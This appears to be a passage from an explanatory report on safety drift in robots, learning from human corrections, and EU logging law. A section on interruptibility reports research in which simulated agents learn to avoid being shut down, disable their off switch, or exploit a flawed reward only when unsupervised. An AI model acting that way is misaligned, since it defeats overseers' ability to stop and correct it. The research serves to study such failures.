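| Trimmed field only | 1,650 mm | 1,750 mm | 100 mm |
| Gripper and filter | 1,970 mm | 1,900 mm | −70 mm |
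| Trimmed field and either delay | 1,810 mm | 1,750 mm | −60 mm |
| All three | 1,970 mm | 1,750 mm | −220 mm |

Each change is safe alone, but any two together are unsafe. With all three, a person walking in at the assumed speed could reach the arm about 0.14 seconds before it stops.

All three people could have carefully checked their change against the original documents, found at least 90 mm to spare, and still missed the problem. The technician would have found the shortfall only by measuring how long the arm took to stop with its new gripper. The arm would probably run for months without hurting anyone, because people rarely walk straight at it at full speed just when it can harm them.

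### Why changes tend to go the same way

Small adjustments tend to reduce a system's safety margin, whereas random ones would sometimes increase it. Safety researchers have proposed several reasons for this tendency. They developed these ideas from industrial, space and military accidents, so applying them to robots is an inference.

The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen modelled this migration in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described work as having three limits. An organisation that spends too much goes out of business, staff with too much to do cannot cope, and a process that becomes too dangerous ends in an accident. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work. Both pressures move practice towards the safety limit every day, whereas a safety campaign lasts a few weeks. The higher threshold in the warehouse fits this model well, because 88 fewer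 stops a day suit the manager as much as the technician.

Rasmussen also noted that extra layers of protection can hide a system's movement toward an accident. If the protective field detects obstacles that the navigation software misses, the technician gets no sign that the software has gotten worse. His model explains the direction of change but has no units, so a company cannot use it to calculate how close it is to an accident.

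In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people at NASA got used to warning signs before launching the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and came to regard that amount of damage as normal, which made the next, slightly worse case easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved had largely followed NASA's rules, so formal approval at every step did not prevent it. Something similar may have happened at Uber, whose test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing the road away from crossings, yet the software still did not treat crossing there as something a pedestrian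 might intend to do.

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, focused more on how separate groups lose track of each other. *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Different units had adapted the written procedures in ways that made sense for their own work. The helicopter crews, for instance, used a different radio frequency from the fighter pilots. Snook called this gradual move away from written procedure "practical drift". It becomes dangerous when groups depend on each other and each assumes that the others still follow the original rules. The fitter, the technician and the shift leader made the same mistake when they relied on the cell's original documents.

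Erik Hollnagel helped to popularise a distinction between "work as imagined", which is the work managers and designers have in mind when they write procedures, and "work as done", which is what people actually do. Uber's procedure required operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal while the car drove itself. This is hard to keep up for hours when nothing happens, as Bainbridge's work on monitoring would predict. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule through infrequent video checks, so managers had evidence well before the crash that practice differed from the procedure.

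Work as done can be better than work as imagined. Uber's trainers taught operators to watch for people crossing anywhere, which was more realistic than the software's assumption about where people cross. A company that responds to every difference between the two by enforcing the written procedure may therefore remove adaptations that keep people safe.

### Measuring drift before an accident

A serious objection to all these theories is that drift is easy to see only in hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew an outcome judged it more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Accident investigators always know the outcome, so they can trace it back through a long series of decisions, which then look like steps towards disaster.

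Workplaces change constantly, and most changes never contribute to an accident. If Herzberg had crossed the road a minute later, Uber might have remembered the move to one operator as a successful simplification. Other companies may have made similar changes without anyone being hurt, but investigators seldom study those cases. If researchers call a change "drift" when an accident follows and "adaptation" when it doesn't, no evidence could count against the theory of drift.

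A company can meet this objection by defining the safe limit in advance and regularly measuring the distance from it. In the robot cell, an inspector could time how long the arm takes to stop, check the size of the field and recalculate the margin. If the changes happened in the order listed, successive inspections would find margins of 250, 90, −70 and −220 mm. A company that had already decided to investigate any margin below 100 mm would do so after the first change, while the cell was still safe.

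For the warehouse vehicle, staff could place a test obstacle in its path 100 times and count the misses. They would expect about 7 at the original threshold and about 16 at the higher one. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance, so staff would learn more from an afternoon of testing than from waiting two months for a collision. The obstacles should include difficult ones such as the low pallet fork.

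Settings need a different check, because the drone studies show that comparing each value with its recommended range is not enough. A company can compare the current configuration with the one it last assessed, but simply counting the differences gives a changed display language the same weight as a changed braking limit. Simulating the whole current configuration is more informative if the simulator is realistic enough.

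Testing the machine itself can also reveal changes that nobody reported, including those not made through a settings menu, such as worn brakes or behaviour a robot has learned from human corrections. It cannot show who changed what or why. Finding that out requires records that people are willing to keep.

Researchers could test the theories in much the same way. They would measure margins at many sites over several years, without knowing where accidents would occur, and see whether sites with shrinking margins had more accidents. Deaths involving robots are too rare for this, as Layne's figures show. A study would have to count more frequent events, such as unplanned contacts between robots and people, and find a way to record the ones that cause no injury.

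## What does a learning robot pick up from human corrections?

A learning robot picks up much of what its supervisors do, including habits they didn't mean to teach. Corrections can teach it to recover from mistakes, but also to react late and grasp objects clumsily. Interruptions can also lead it to treat a useful task as worthless.

If an operator takes the controls for five seconds and the recording goes into the next round of training, the new policy will behave differently on every later run, much as the warehouse vehicle did after the technician lowered its sensitivity. This change is harder to inspect than a menu setting because learned behavior has no single stored value to check.

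### Why copying people is not enough

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task many times while the system records the sensor readings and the person's action at each moment. A neural network then learns to predict the action from the readings.

A small error can take the policy into a situation that the demonstrations don't cover. For example, someone who always picks up a cup cleanly never shows the robot what to do when the cup has tipped over. The policy is more likely to err again in such a situation, which takes it even further from the demonstrations.

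Suppose a policy errs on 0.1% of steps in familiar situations, but after its first error every remaining step goes wrong. In a task of 100 steps, the policy will take about 5 wrong steps on average. In a task twice as long, it will take about 19, nearly four times as many. A policy that recovered from each error immediately would take only 0.1 wrong steps in the short task and 0.2 in the long one. The number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length if the policy can't recover, and in proportion to the length if it can.

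Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the classic remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). As *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it, the expert teaches the policy how to recover from its own past mistakes. The loop works as follows:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
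2. The policy runs, and the system records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert supplies the right action for each of those situations.
4. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on a separate test.

The expert can share control with the policy in early rounds. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes this as a mixture that gives the expert weight β and the policy weight 1 − β. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the average of β over the rounds must shrink towards zero, so that what happens depends increasingly on the policy's own choices. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, and it outperformed earlier methods. It learned to steer a kart from a human player's examples and to play Super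 Mario Bros. from a planning program's.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger works better when a planning program supplies the correct actions than when a person does, because a person has to label thousands of recorded moments without feeling how the robot responds. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues proposed HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), in which a supervisor watches the robot and takes the controls only when it seems necessary. The policy learns to copy what the supervisor does during those takeovers.

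Later methods differ mainly in how they use the rest of the run. As Teegavarapu and colleagues summarise them, Sirius (2023) copies both the robot's actions and the person's but weights them differently. HIL-SERL (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. It stores the person's actions alongside the robot's as experience and relies on few assumptions about how good they are.

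Human corrections take a lot of effort to collect, so some researchers tried to generate more training examples from each one. *IntervenGen* (2024) divides each run into the robot's mistake and the person's recovery. It then lets the policy make new mistakes in simulation and replays the recovery motion to correct them. One person's way of recovering can therefore appear in the training data far more often than that person performed it.

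Other researchers tried to standardise how operators take over. In *RaC* (2025), the operator first returns the robot to a familiar position and then completes the part of the task that went wrong. The run ends there, because any later steps would start from a position the robot might never have reached alone.

### π∗0.6

Physical Intelligence, a US robotics company, combined corrections with the robot's own experience in a model called π∗0.6. It is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a training method that repeats three steps:

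1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over remotely to correct mistakes.
2. A second network learns to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a very poor score.
3. The developers use these estimates to label each of the robot's actions. An action gets the label "positive" if it led to enough progress compared with the estimate, and "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds and learns to produce actions that match a given label. When the robot works, it gets the "positive" label.

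Corrections skip the assessment in step 3 because the developers always label them "positive". Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiments, nearly a third of takeovers left the arm further from its goal, and those motions would count as good examples under this rule.

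The tasks took up to 10 minutes and included folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso on a commercial machine. Compared with tuning the same model only on demonstrations, adding the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour for both espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

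It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, the developers used no corrections, and successes per hour still rose by 50% over two rounds, each with 300 attempts split across four robots. In another test without corrections, the robot learned over two rounds of 600 attempts to fold a shirt with its collar facing up 97% of the time. For box assembly, each round included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level after the second. The developers did not train the box policy without corrections for comparison.

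The developers start each round of training from the original pre-trained model instead of the previous round's policy, which they found useful for keeping the robot's behaviour from drifting. The old recordings stay in the data, however, so a bad correction can influence every later round.

### Fleets that share one policy

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a group of 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, brewed tea, mixed cocktails, made juice and packed shoes. A central computer trained a single policy on their pooled experience and sent them an update every 50 training steps. Corrections were stored together with the robots' own actions, and a run that succeeded with help got the same label as one that succeeded without it.

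After four hours, when the robots had about 60 hours of experience between them, the policy averaged 0.95 out of 1 across eight tasks. On the four longest tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.73 for HG-DAgger and 0.77 for Physical Intelligence's method. Wang and colleagues had adapted that method to learn many tasks at once, so the comparison may understate what the original can do.

*HIL-UMI* (2026) points out that corrections on physical robots are hard to scale because they tie up both machines and operators. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) therefore used corrections only to prepare the policy. After that, up to 96 robots learned from one another's successes. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the run ended, searched successful runs for similar moments and trained more heavily on what the robots had done there. Success rates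 on five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%, in 120 trials per task on robots that had supplied no training data. For packing phones, the fleet learning stage raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. People still had to reset the scene and judge whether each run had succeeded.

The same takeover can therefore have quite different effects depending on the method:

| Method | Use of the person's actions | Use of the robot's own actions |
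|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Examples to copy | None |
| Sirius | Weighted examples to copy | Weighted examples to copy |
| HIL-SERL | Experience for trial-and-error learning | Experience for trial-and-error learning |
| Amin and colleagues | Always good examples | Good or bad examples, depending on estimated progress |
| Wang and colleagues | Experience, with the run's outcome as its reward | Experience, with the run's outcome as its reward |
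| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Examples to copy, only while preparing the policy | Examples to copy afterwards, if the run succeeded |

### Operators who disagree about when to step in

Researchers have measured how much operators differ, but only in small groups. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with varying experience supervised a robot arm as it hung mugs, for 25 runs in each of three rounds. The share of control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for the first operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for the second, and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. All three policies needed less help over time, but the second operator initially intervened about twice as much as the others.

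Experience explains some of this variation. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, novices stepped in earlier than other users, but the choice of tunnel affected timing more (effect size 0.31) than experience did (0.10). *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that people's decisions to correct a robot also depend on its preceding motion, not only its current position, which fits the finding that people react to stalled progress.

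The timing of a takeover can affect what a robot learns. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), a correction can serve as a label for wrong behaviour and its absence as an endorsement, and inaccurate labels impair learning. A novice who steps in early may then label an acceptable motion as wrong. An experienced operator who waits 20 seconds to see whether the robot frees itself may label being stuck as acceptable.

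One solution is for the robot to learn the operator's habits along with the task. *MILE* (2025) models when and how a person intervenes, so the system can interpret both a takeover and a decision to wait. In a user study with a real robot, it predicted the timing of interventions better than two other methods. But it learns from what people did, so it may still work poorly when an operator was distracted or saw the problem too late.

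### Late takeovers

Even an attentive operator needs time to react. Suppose a robot takes 30 actions per second and the operator intervenes two seconds after things start to go wrong. That leaves 60 bad actions before each intervention, or 6,000 over 100 interventions. HG-DAgger ignores these actions, but a method that treats every action the operator didn't interrupt as acceptable would learn from them.

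*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) accounts for operators' delay by treating the situations shortly before a takeover as ones to avoid. It assumes that an operator steps in once the errors within a recent time window add up to more than a threshold, and that patient operators react later because their threshold is higher. It also assumes that operators act optimally once they have control, although real corrections vary in quality.

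The start of a takeover can also be a poor example, because operators hesitate or jerk the controls. The developers of the 96-robot system marked each video frame as human or robot control and discarded the opening moments of every takeover. They also left out the examples that the policy fitted worst in each batch. They acknowledged that a poor fit doesn't prove the person was wrong, so this filter could remove a rare but essential correction.

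There is some direct evidence that the timing of corrections affects what a robot learns. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), operators could inspect the robot's planned motion and correct it before the robot made a mistake. Policies trained on these early corrections made substantially fewer unnecessary recovery movements than policies trained on corrections made after a mistake. A robot that has mostly seen people fix bad grasps may learn the fix as part of the task and perform it even when the grasp was fine.

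### Hidden help and shared habits

Unrecorded help makes a policy look better than it is. Suppose a robot completes 70 of 100 runs alone, an operator rescues 20 and 10 fail. A system that records only outcomes would show a 90% success rate, but the robot would have managed 70% without the operator. In the mug-hanging study, by the third round, only 40% to 55% of each operator's runs had needed no takeover. Recording only whether the mug ended up in place would have missed this.

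Research teams can avoid the problem when they test a finished policy. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave full marks for a step in their longer tasks only if the robot completed it without help. Everyday operation is more vulnerable because an operator may nudge an object into reach without touching the controls, and a marker for human control won't record that. Nobody seems to have measured how much such help inflates the success rates of robots in commercial use.

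A shared policy can also spread one operator's habits to every robot in a fleet. If the three mug-hanging operators had pooled their first-round corrections, and their runs had been equally long, the one who intervened most would have supplied about 52% of the correction time (34.6 of every 67.1 minutes). That operator's preferred grip would have dominated the data only because the operator was less patient.

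There is good evidence that people's habits differ when they correct robots, but little on how far those habits spread. A person's corrections can follow a workable strategy that differs from the policy's own. A policy that blends a grasp from the left with one from the right, for example, could reach for a point in between and miss. The fleet results described above report success and speed, which would not show whether every robot had copied one person's odd but effective grip. To test for this, researchers could train two otherwise identical fleets with different operators and compare how the robots move.

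Some methods already copy people less strictly. Teegavarapu and colleagues built one, Q-OIL, on their findings. It gives the policy a bonus for trying what the person did but lets it settle on something better. A robot trained this way put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, while one trained on corrections without the bonus never did. *BEE* (2026) keeps the policy close to the human motion only in the directions where corrections are consistent. It averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. Neither result shows what happens when many operators with conflicting habits train the same fleet.

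### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns from rewards can also change its choice of task in response to interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1.0 for bringing boxes in from outside, which the owner considers more important. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort.

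The outdoor task earns 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, so a learner that averages the rewards it actually received stays indoors, where it earns 0.6. A learner that values the outdoor task as if nobody would interrupt it compares 1.0 with 0.6 and goes outside, as the owner intended.

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in just this way. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards the latest result:

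Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning takes the maximum over possible next actions a′, whereas Sarsa uses the action that actually followed.

Suppose the robot currently values going outside at 0.8. Going out earns nothing in itself, carrying a box then earns 1.0, and shutting down earns 0. Let α be 0.5 and, for simplicity, γ be 1. The robot goes outside and a person shuts it down:

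- **Sarsa** uses the shutdown, so the new estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. Staying indoors now looks better.
- **Q-learning** uses the best action available, carrying a box, so the new estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.9.

Over many trips, with smaller and smaller adjustments, Sarsa's estimate approaches 0.5 and Q-learning's approaches 1.0. The Q-learning result holds if the system records "shut down" as the action when the robot is interrupted. If the system instead records that the robot carried a box and earned nothing, Q-learning's estimate for carrying will also approach 0.5. The method therefore depends partly on an accurate record of who chose the action.

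### What the theorem requires

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if its choices eventually become the best ones for a world in which nobody interrupts it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property under the following conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the robot can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The adjustments α shrink over time, slowly enough for learning to continue but fast enough for the estimates to settle. Formally, their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.
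- The robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its own choices increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate.
- An interruption takes effect with a probability that starts below 1 and rises towards 1.

Sarsa isn't safely interruptible in general, but a small change makes it so. In the modified version, when someone interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

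The condition on interruptions is awkward for a physical machine because the robot must occasionally carry on after someone has pressed the button. Under one schedule in the paper, a press takes effect with probability 1 − *c*/log *t*. With *c* set to 1, about 7% of presses would still have no effect after a million steps. No factory could accept such an emergency stop. The condition is meant for cases where people always interrupt at the same point, so the robot would otherwise never learn what lies beyond it. In the rain example, the robot gets that experience on dry days anyway.

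### When other people's choices replace the robot's

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to any case where the executed action may differ from the policy's choice, including automatic safety limits and damaged motors as well as human overrides. They proved that Q-learning, if it keeps trying every action in every state, learns the policy that would be best without the modification. "Virtual" Sarsa, which updates its estimates with the policy's own choice, learns the same policy. "Empirical" Sarsa, which uses the executed action, takes future modifications into account but ignores the current one. Methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward take all modifications into account.

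They tested these differences in small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the robot on its way to a goal unless the robot first disabled its off switch. In another, the robot could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements became random. The whisky stands for any damage that makes a robot less able to carry out the actions it chooses.

| Learning method | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
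|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies (search for the highest reward) | Yes | No |

The methods that left the off switch alone did so because they ignored modifications, which is also why they failed to avoid the damage. Virtual Sarsa was less reliable than it appears in the table, since individual runs sometimes switched between leaving the off switch alone and disabling it.

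A third experiment added a supervisor who simulated the policy before letting it act for real and stopped it if it exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw both in simulation and in reality, so the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa chose a simulated task with no supervision. Evolution strategies behaved properly in simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt call the methods that got caught arguably preferable, because they make the faulty reward obvious.

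### How far this applies to robots trained offline

This theory doesn't apply to HG-DAgger, which learns from examples rather than rewards. Because its policy only copies people, it has no estimate of future reward that an interruption could lower. Its risks come from how good the examples are and how they are selected, and it can copy a bad recovery even though it receives no reward for doing so.

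π∗0.6 is closer to the theory, although its developers train it offline, in batches. A takeover can't change the policy during the run, but it can do so after the next round of training. The network that estimates progress learns from what happened in all the recorded attempts, including those with help, so in this respect it resembles Sarsa more than Q-learning.

An operator's help can bias such an estimate in the opposite direction from the rain. Suppose a robot holding a cup by its rim would finish the task alone 40% of the time, and an operator rescues three quarters of the other attempts. The recordings then show success in 85% of cases, so the awkward grip looks nearly harmless. Actions that lead to that grip may get a "positive" label, and the robot may come to rely on rescues without anyone intending it.

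Wang and colleagues' method favours the better actions recorded in similar situations, which makes it more like Q-learning. But some of those actions come from skilled operators, so a rescue can raise the value estimate even if the robot's policy cannot yet perform the rescue. They also found that estimates calculated over many steps worked less well during live training, possibly because those steps mixed human and robot control.

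Teegavarapu and colleagues observed a related failure in simulation. When they gave a bonus for human takeovers and used a single estimate of future reward, the bonus spread back to the situations that had prompted the takeovers, so situations in which the robot had been failing looked valuable. In a simple grid world, the policy got stuck and never reached its goal. Keeping the bonus out of the estimates for earlier situations solved the problem, and performance stayed stable across a 50-fold range of bonus sizes.

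The proofs don't carry over to these robots. They assume a table with an entry for every situation and unlimited practice, but a robot with cameras never sees exactly the same image twice and may train on fewer than a thousand attempts per round. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can always be made safely interruptible. Developers can still use the theory to decide which bias to look for. They could run the old and new policies without help and count how often each gets into situations where operators used to step in. If the new policy does so more often and fails there, it may have learned from the earlier rescues to take risks that it cannot handle alone.

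## What do laws and standards require to be recorded?

Laws on robots and driverless cars mostly require records of injuries, crashes and software changes, but seldom of a person stopping, resetting or advising a machine. The most detailed European duties had not started to apply by December 2026. They fall mainly on manufacturers, although it is usually the customer's staff who intervene. A developer who wants to know how often operators rescued a robot therefore depends largely on what the operating company chose to write down.

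### Logging and oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as assigning tasks to workers according to their behaviour. A system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside assessment before sale under the product laws listed in Annex I.

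Article 12 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system. They must also support monitoring by the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

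The EU AI Act's article on logging prescribes neither a format nor specific fields, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. However, logs for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data must record when each use began and ended and who verified the results. No equivalent provision requires a robot's log to name the person who overrides the robot.

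Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist the tendency to rely on them too much, disregard or override their output, and halt them safely, for example with a stop button. It does not itself require anyone to record an override or a stop. A log might show that a robot stopped without showing that a person stopped it.

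Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months and immediately report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. But the duty to keep logs covers only what the system generates automatically. If an operator nudges a cup into a robot's reach and the software doesn't detect it, the deployer has no log entry to keep.

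The Act also defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a system goes on the market that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A change counts only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. Anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

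When a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The maker of a high-risk robot could therefore plan for it to learn from operators' corrections, but would have to anticipate how those corrections would change its behaviour. This is difficult when operators differ as much as those in the mug-hanging study.

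### What the 2026 amendments changed

None of these duties on high-risk systems applied in December 2026. They were due to start in August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

| Date | What starts to apply |
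|---|---|
| 20 October 2026 | National penalties for breaches of the new Machinery Regulation |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation as a whole, replacing a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems under Annex I, and the latest date for equivalent rules on machinery |

The amendments also largely removed machinery from the AI Act. They moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products in Section B, and Articles 12, 14 and 26 are not among them. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the law gives it.

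These delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including logging and human oversight. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, logs kept by providers, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The list does not include Article 26, which contains the duty to keep logs for six months. A factory that uses an AI-controlled robot may therefore never come under that duty, unless the robot also has one of the uses in Annex III.

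*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than eliminating them. It adds that the practical effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. This description seems fair for manufacturers, but the missing article looks more like a reduction for the companies that use the robots.

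Many robots will fall outside the high-risk category. Under the amendments, AI intended solely to optimise performance, assist users or provide convenience does not fulfil a safety function. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's navigation software uses AI to avoid obstacles, while separate laser scanners protect people. The maker could argue that the AI only keeps the vehicle moving efficiently. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, so the argument depends on how well the scanners would protect people if the AI failed.

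### What machines must record from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or first used in the EU. It covers factory robots and warehouse vehicles, but not road vehicles or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. Annex III of this regulation contains the technical requirements, and three of them concern records:

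| What the machine must record | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a legitimate or illegitimate intervention in the software, or of a change to the software or its configuration | All machines with such software | No period given |
| Data relating to an intervention, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All machines with such software | Five years after the upload |
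| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic, designed for varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

The requirement to record both legitimate and illegitimate interventions is useful because a machine often cannot distinguish between them. A technician who lowers a setting alone on a night shift should leave the same evidence as an engineer with a signed change request. But Annex III does not require the evidence to include the person's name or the reason. An entry showing only that a value changed from 1.5 to 2.0 at 03:10 might be enough to comply.

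The wording also leaves room for dispute about which software it covers. The sentence on configuration changes refers simply to the software installed on the machine, which would include the warehouse vehicle's navigation settings. But it appears in a section on protecting machines against corruption, and the preceding paragraphs concern software that is critical for safety or compliance, so a manufacturer could reasonably read it as covering only that software. On that reading, the law might not require any record of the technician's change.

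The regulation doesn't define "intervention" either. In context, it seems to mean interference with software or with the hardware that gives access to it. That is much narrower than any action that changes what a robot does, so pressing a stop button would probably not count.

The five-year period is clear for new software but not for other changes. If a manufacturer uploads a new version of the safety software on 1 March 2027, the log must cover it until 1 March 2032. If a technician changes a safety setting in June 2027 without uploading anything, the text gives no obvious date from which to count the five years.

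The regulation requires the most dangerous changes to be prevented as well as recorded. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine's own learning may change settings or rules in ways that could cause a hazardous situation. If the "sensitivity" menu controls the safety scanners, a compliant vehicle should refuse a dangerous value.

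The regulation takes a similar approach to work behind an open gate. A machine may run with a guard open or a protective device disabled only in a special mode, which must block all other modes, require the worker to keep holding a control, allow hazardous movement only under reduced risk, and prevent anyone from starting such movement by triggering a sensor. If the designer cannot meet all four conditions, the mode must activate other protection. Such a mode removes one of the main incentives to bypass an interlock, but Annex III does not expressly require the machine to record each time a worker selects the mode.

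### Remote supervision of mobile machines

The regulation requires machines that travel and work without constant human interaction to have, where relevant, a "supervisory function" that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts that person to dangerous situations. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must be available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. Driverless cars receive much broader help, including answers to questions about what the car has detected and proposals for a new path.

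The regulation does not separately require a log of the supervisor's commands. The five-year record may cover them if they count as interventions, but the regulation does not define "intervention". A manufacturer that wants to be sure of complying would log them anyway.

### Who keeps the records

Most of these duties end when the robot is sold. *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes the requirements as aimed at machinery manufacturers. A manufacturer has to build the logging functions, but Annex III does not specify who stores the data once a factory owns the robot. The data will probably be stored in the robot's controller or the manufacturer's cloud service, depending on the contract.

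The five-year and one-year records exist exclusively to demonstrate that the machine meets Annex III. An authority can obtain them by making a reasoned request, but nobody has to submit them routinely. The regulation also doesn't require the factory to read them, so a robot could record 50 changes to its settings in a year without anyone at the factory having to review one.

Factories have separate duties as employers under Directive 2009/104/EC, the EU law on the use of work equipment, which each member state applies through its own legislation. If an event such as modification work or an accident might have made equipment unsafe, the employer must arrange a special inspection and keep the results available for the authorities. This could apply to the robot cell after a fitter installed the heavier gripper. It is less certain to apply after a shift leader trims 150 mm from a scanner's field,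 because the shift leader may not regard the change as modification work.

Robots already in use will not need the new logging functions, because machines placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 may remain in circulation. A robot installed in December 2026 and kept for 15 years will run without these functions until late 2041.

### When a change makes the user a manufacturer

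A factory takes on a manufacturer's duties if it makes a substantial modification to a machine. The Machinery Regulation defines this more narrowly than the AI Act does. All of the following must be true:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
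4. As a result, the machine needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

The fourth condition excludes many risky adjustments. In the robot cell described earlier, a heavier gripper, a dust filter and a trimmed scanner field together left the protective distance 220 mm too short. These changes would meet the first three conditions if the manufacturer had not planned for them. But the factory could correct the problem by enlarging the field again, which requires no new protective device, so the cell would have been unsafe without undergoing a substantial modification. If the factory had no room for a larger field and needed a fence with an interlocked gate, the changes could count as a substantial modification.

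The AI Act's definition has no such condition. A lowered detection threshold could qualify if it affected a high-risk system's compliance, even though it could be fixed by restoring the old value. Once machinery gets its own AI requirements, the wording of the delegated acts will show whether the Commission has carried over any of this wider approach.

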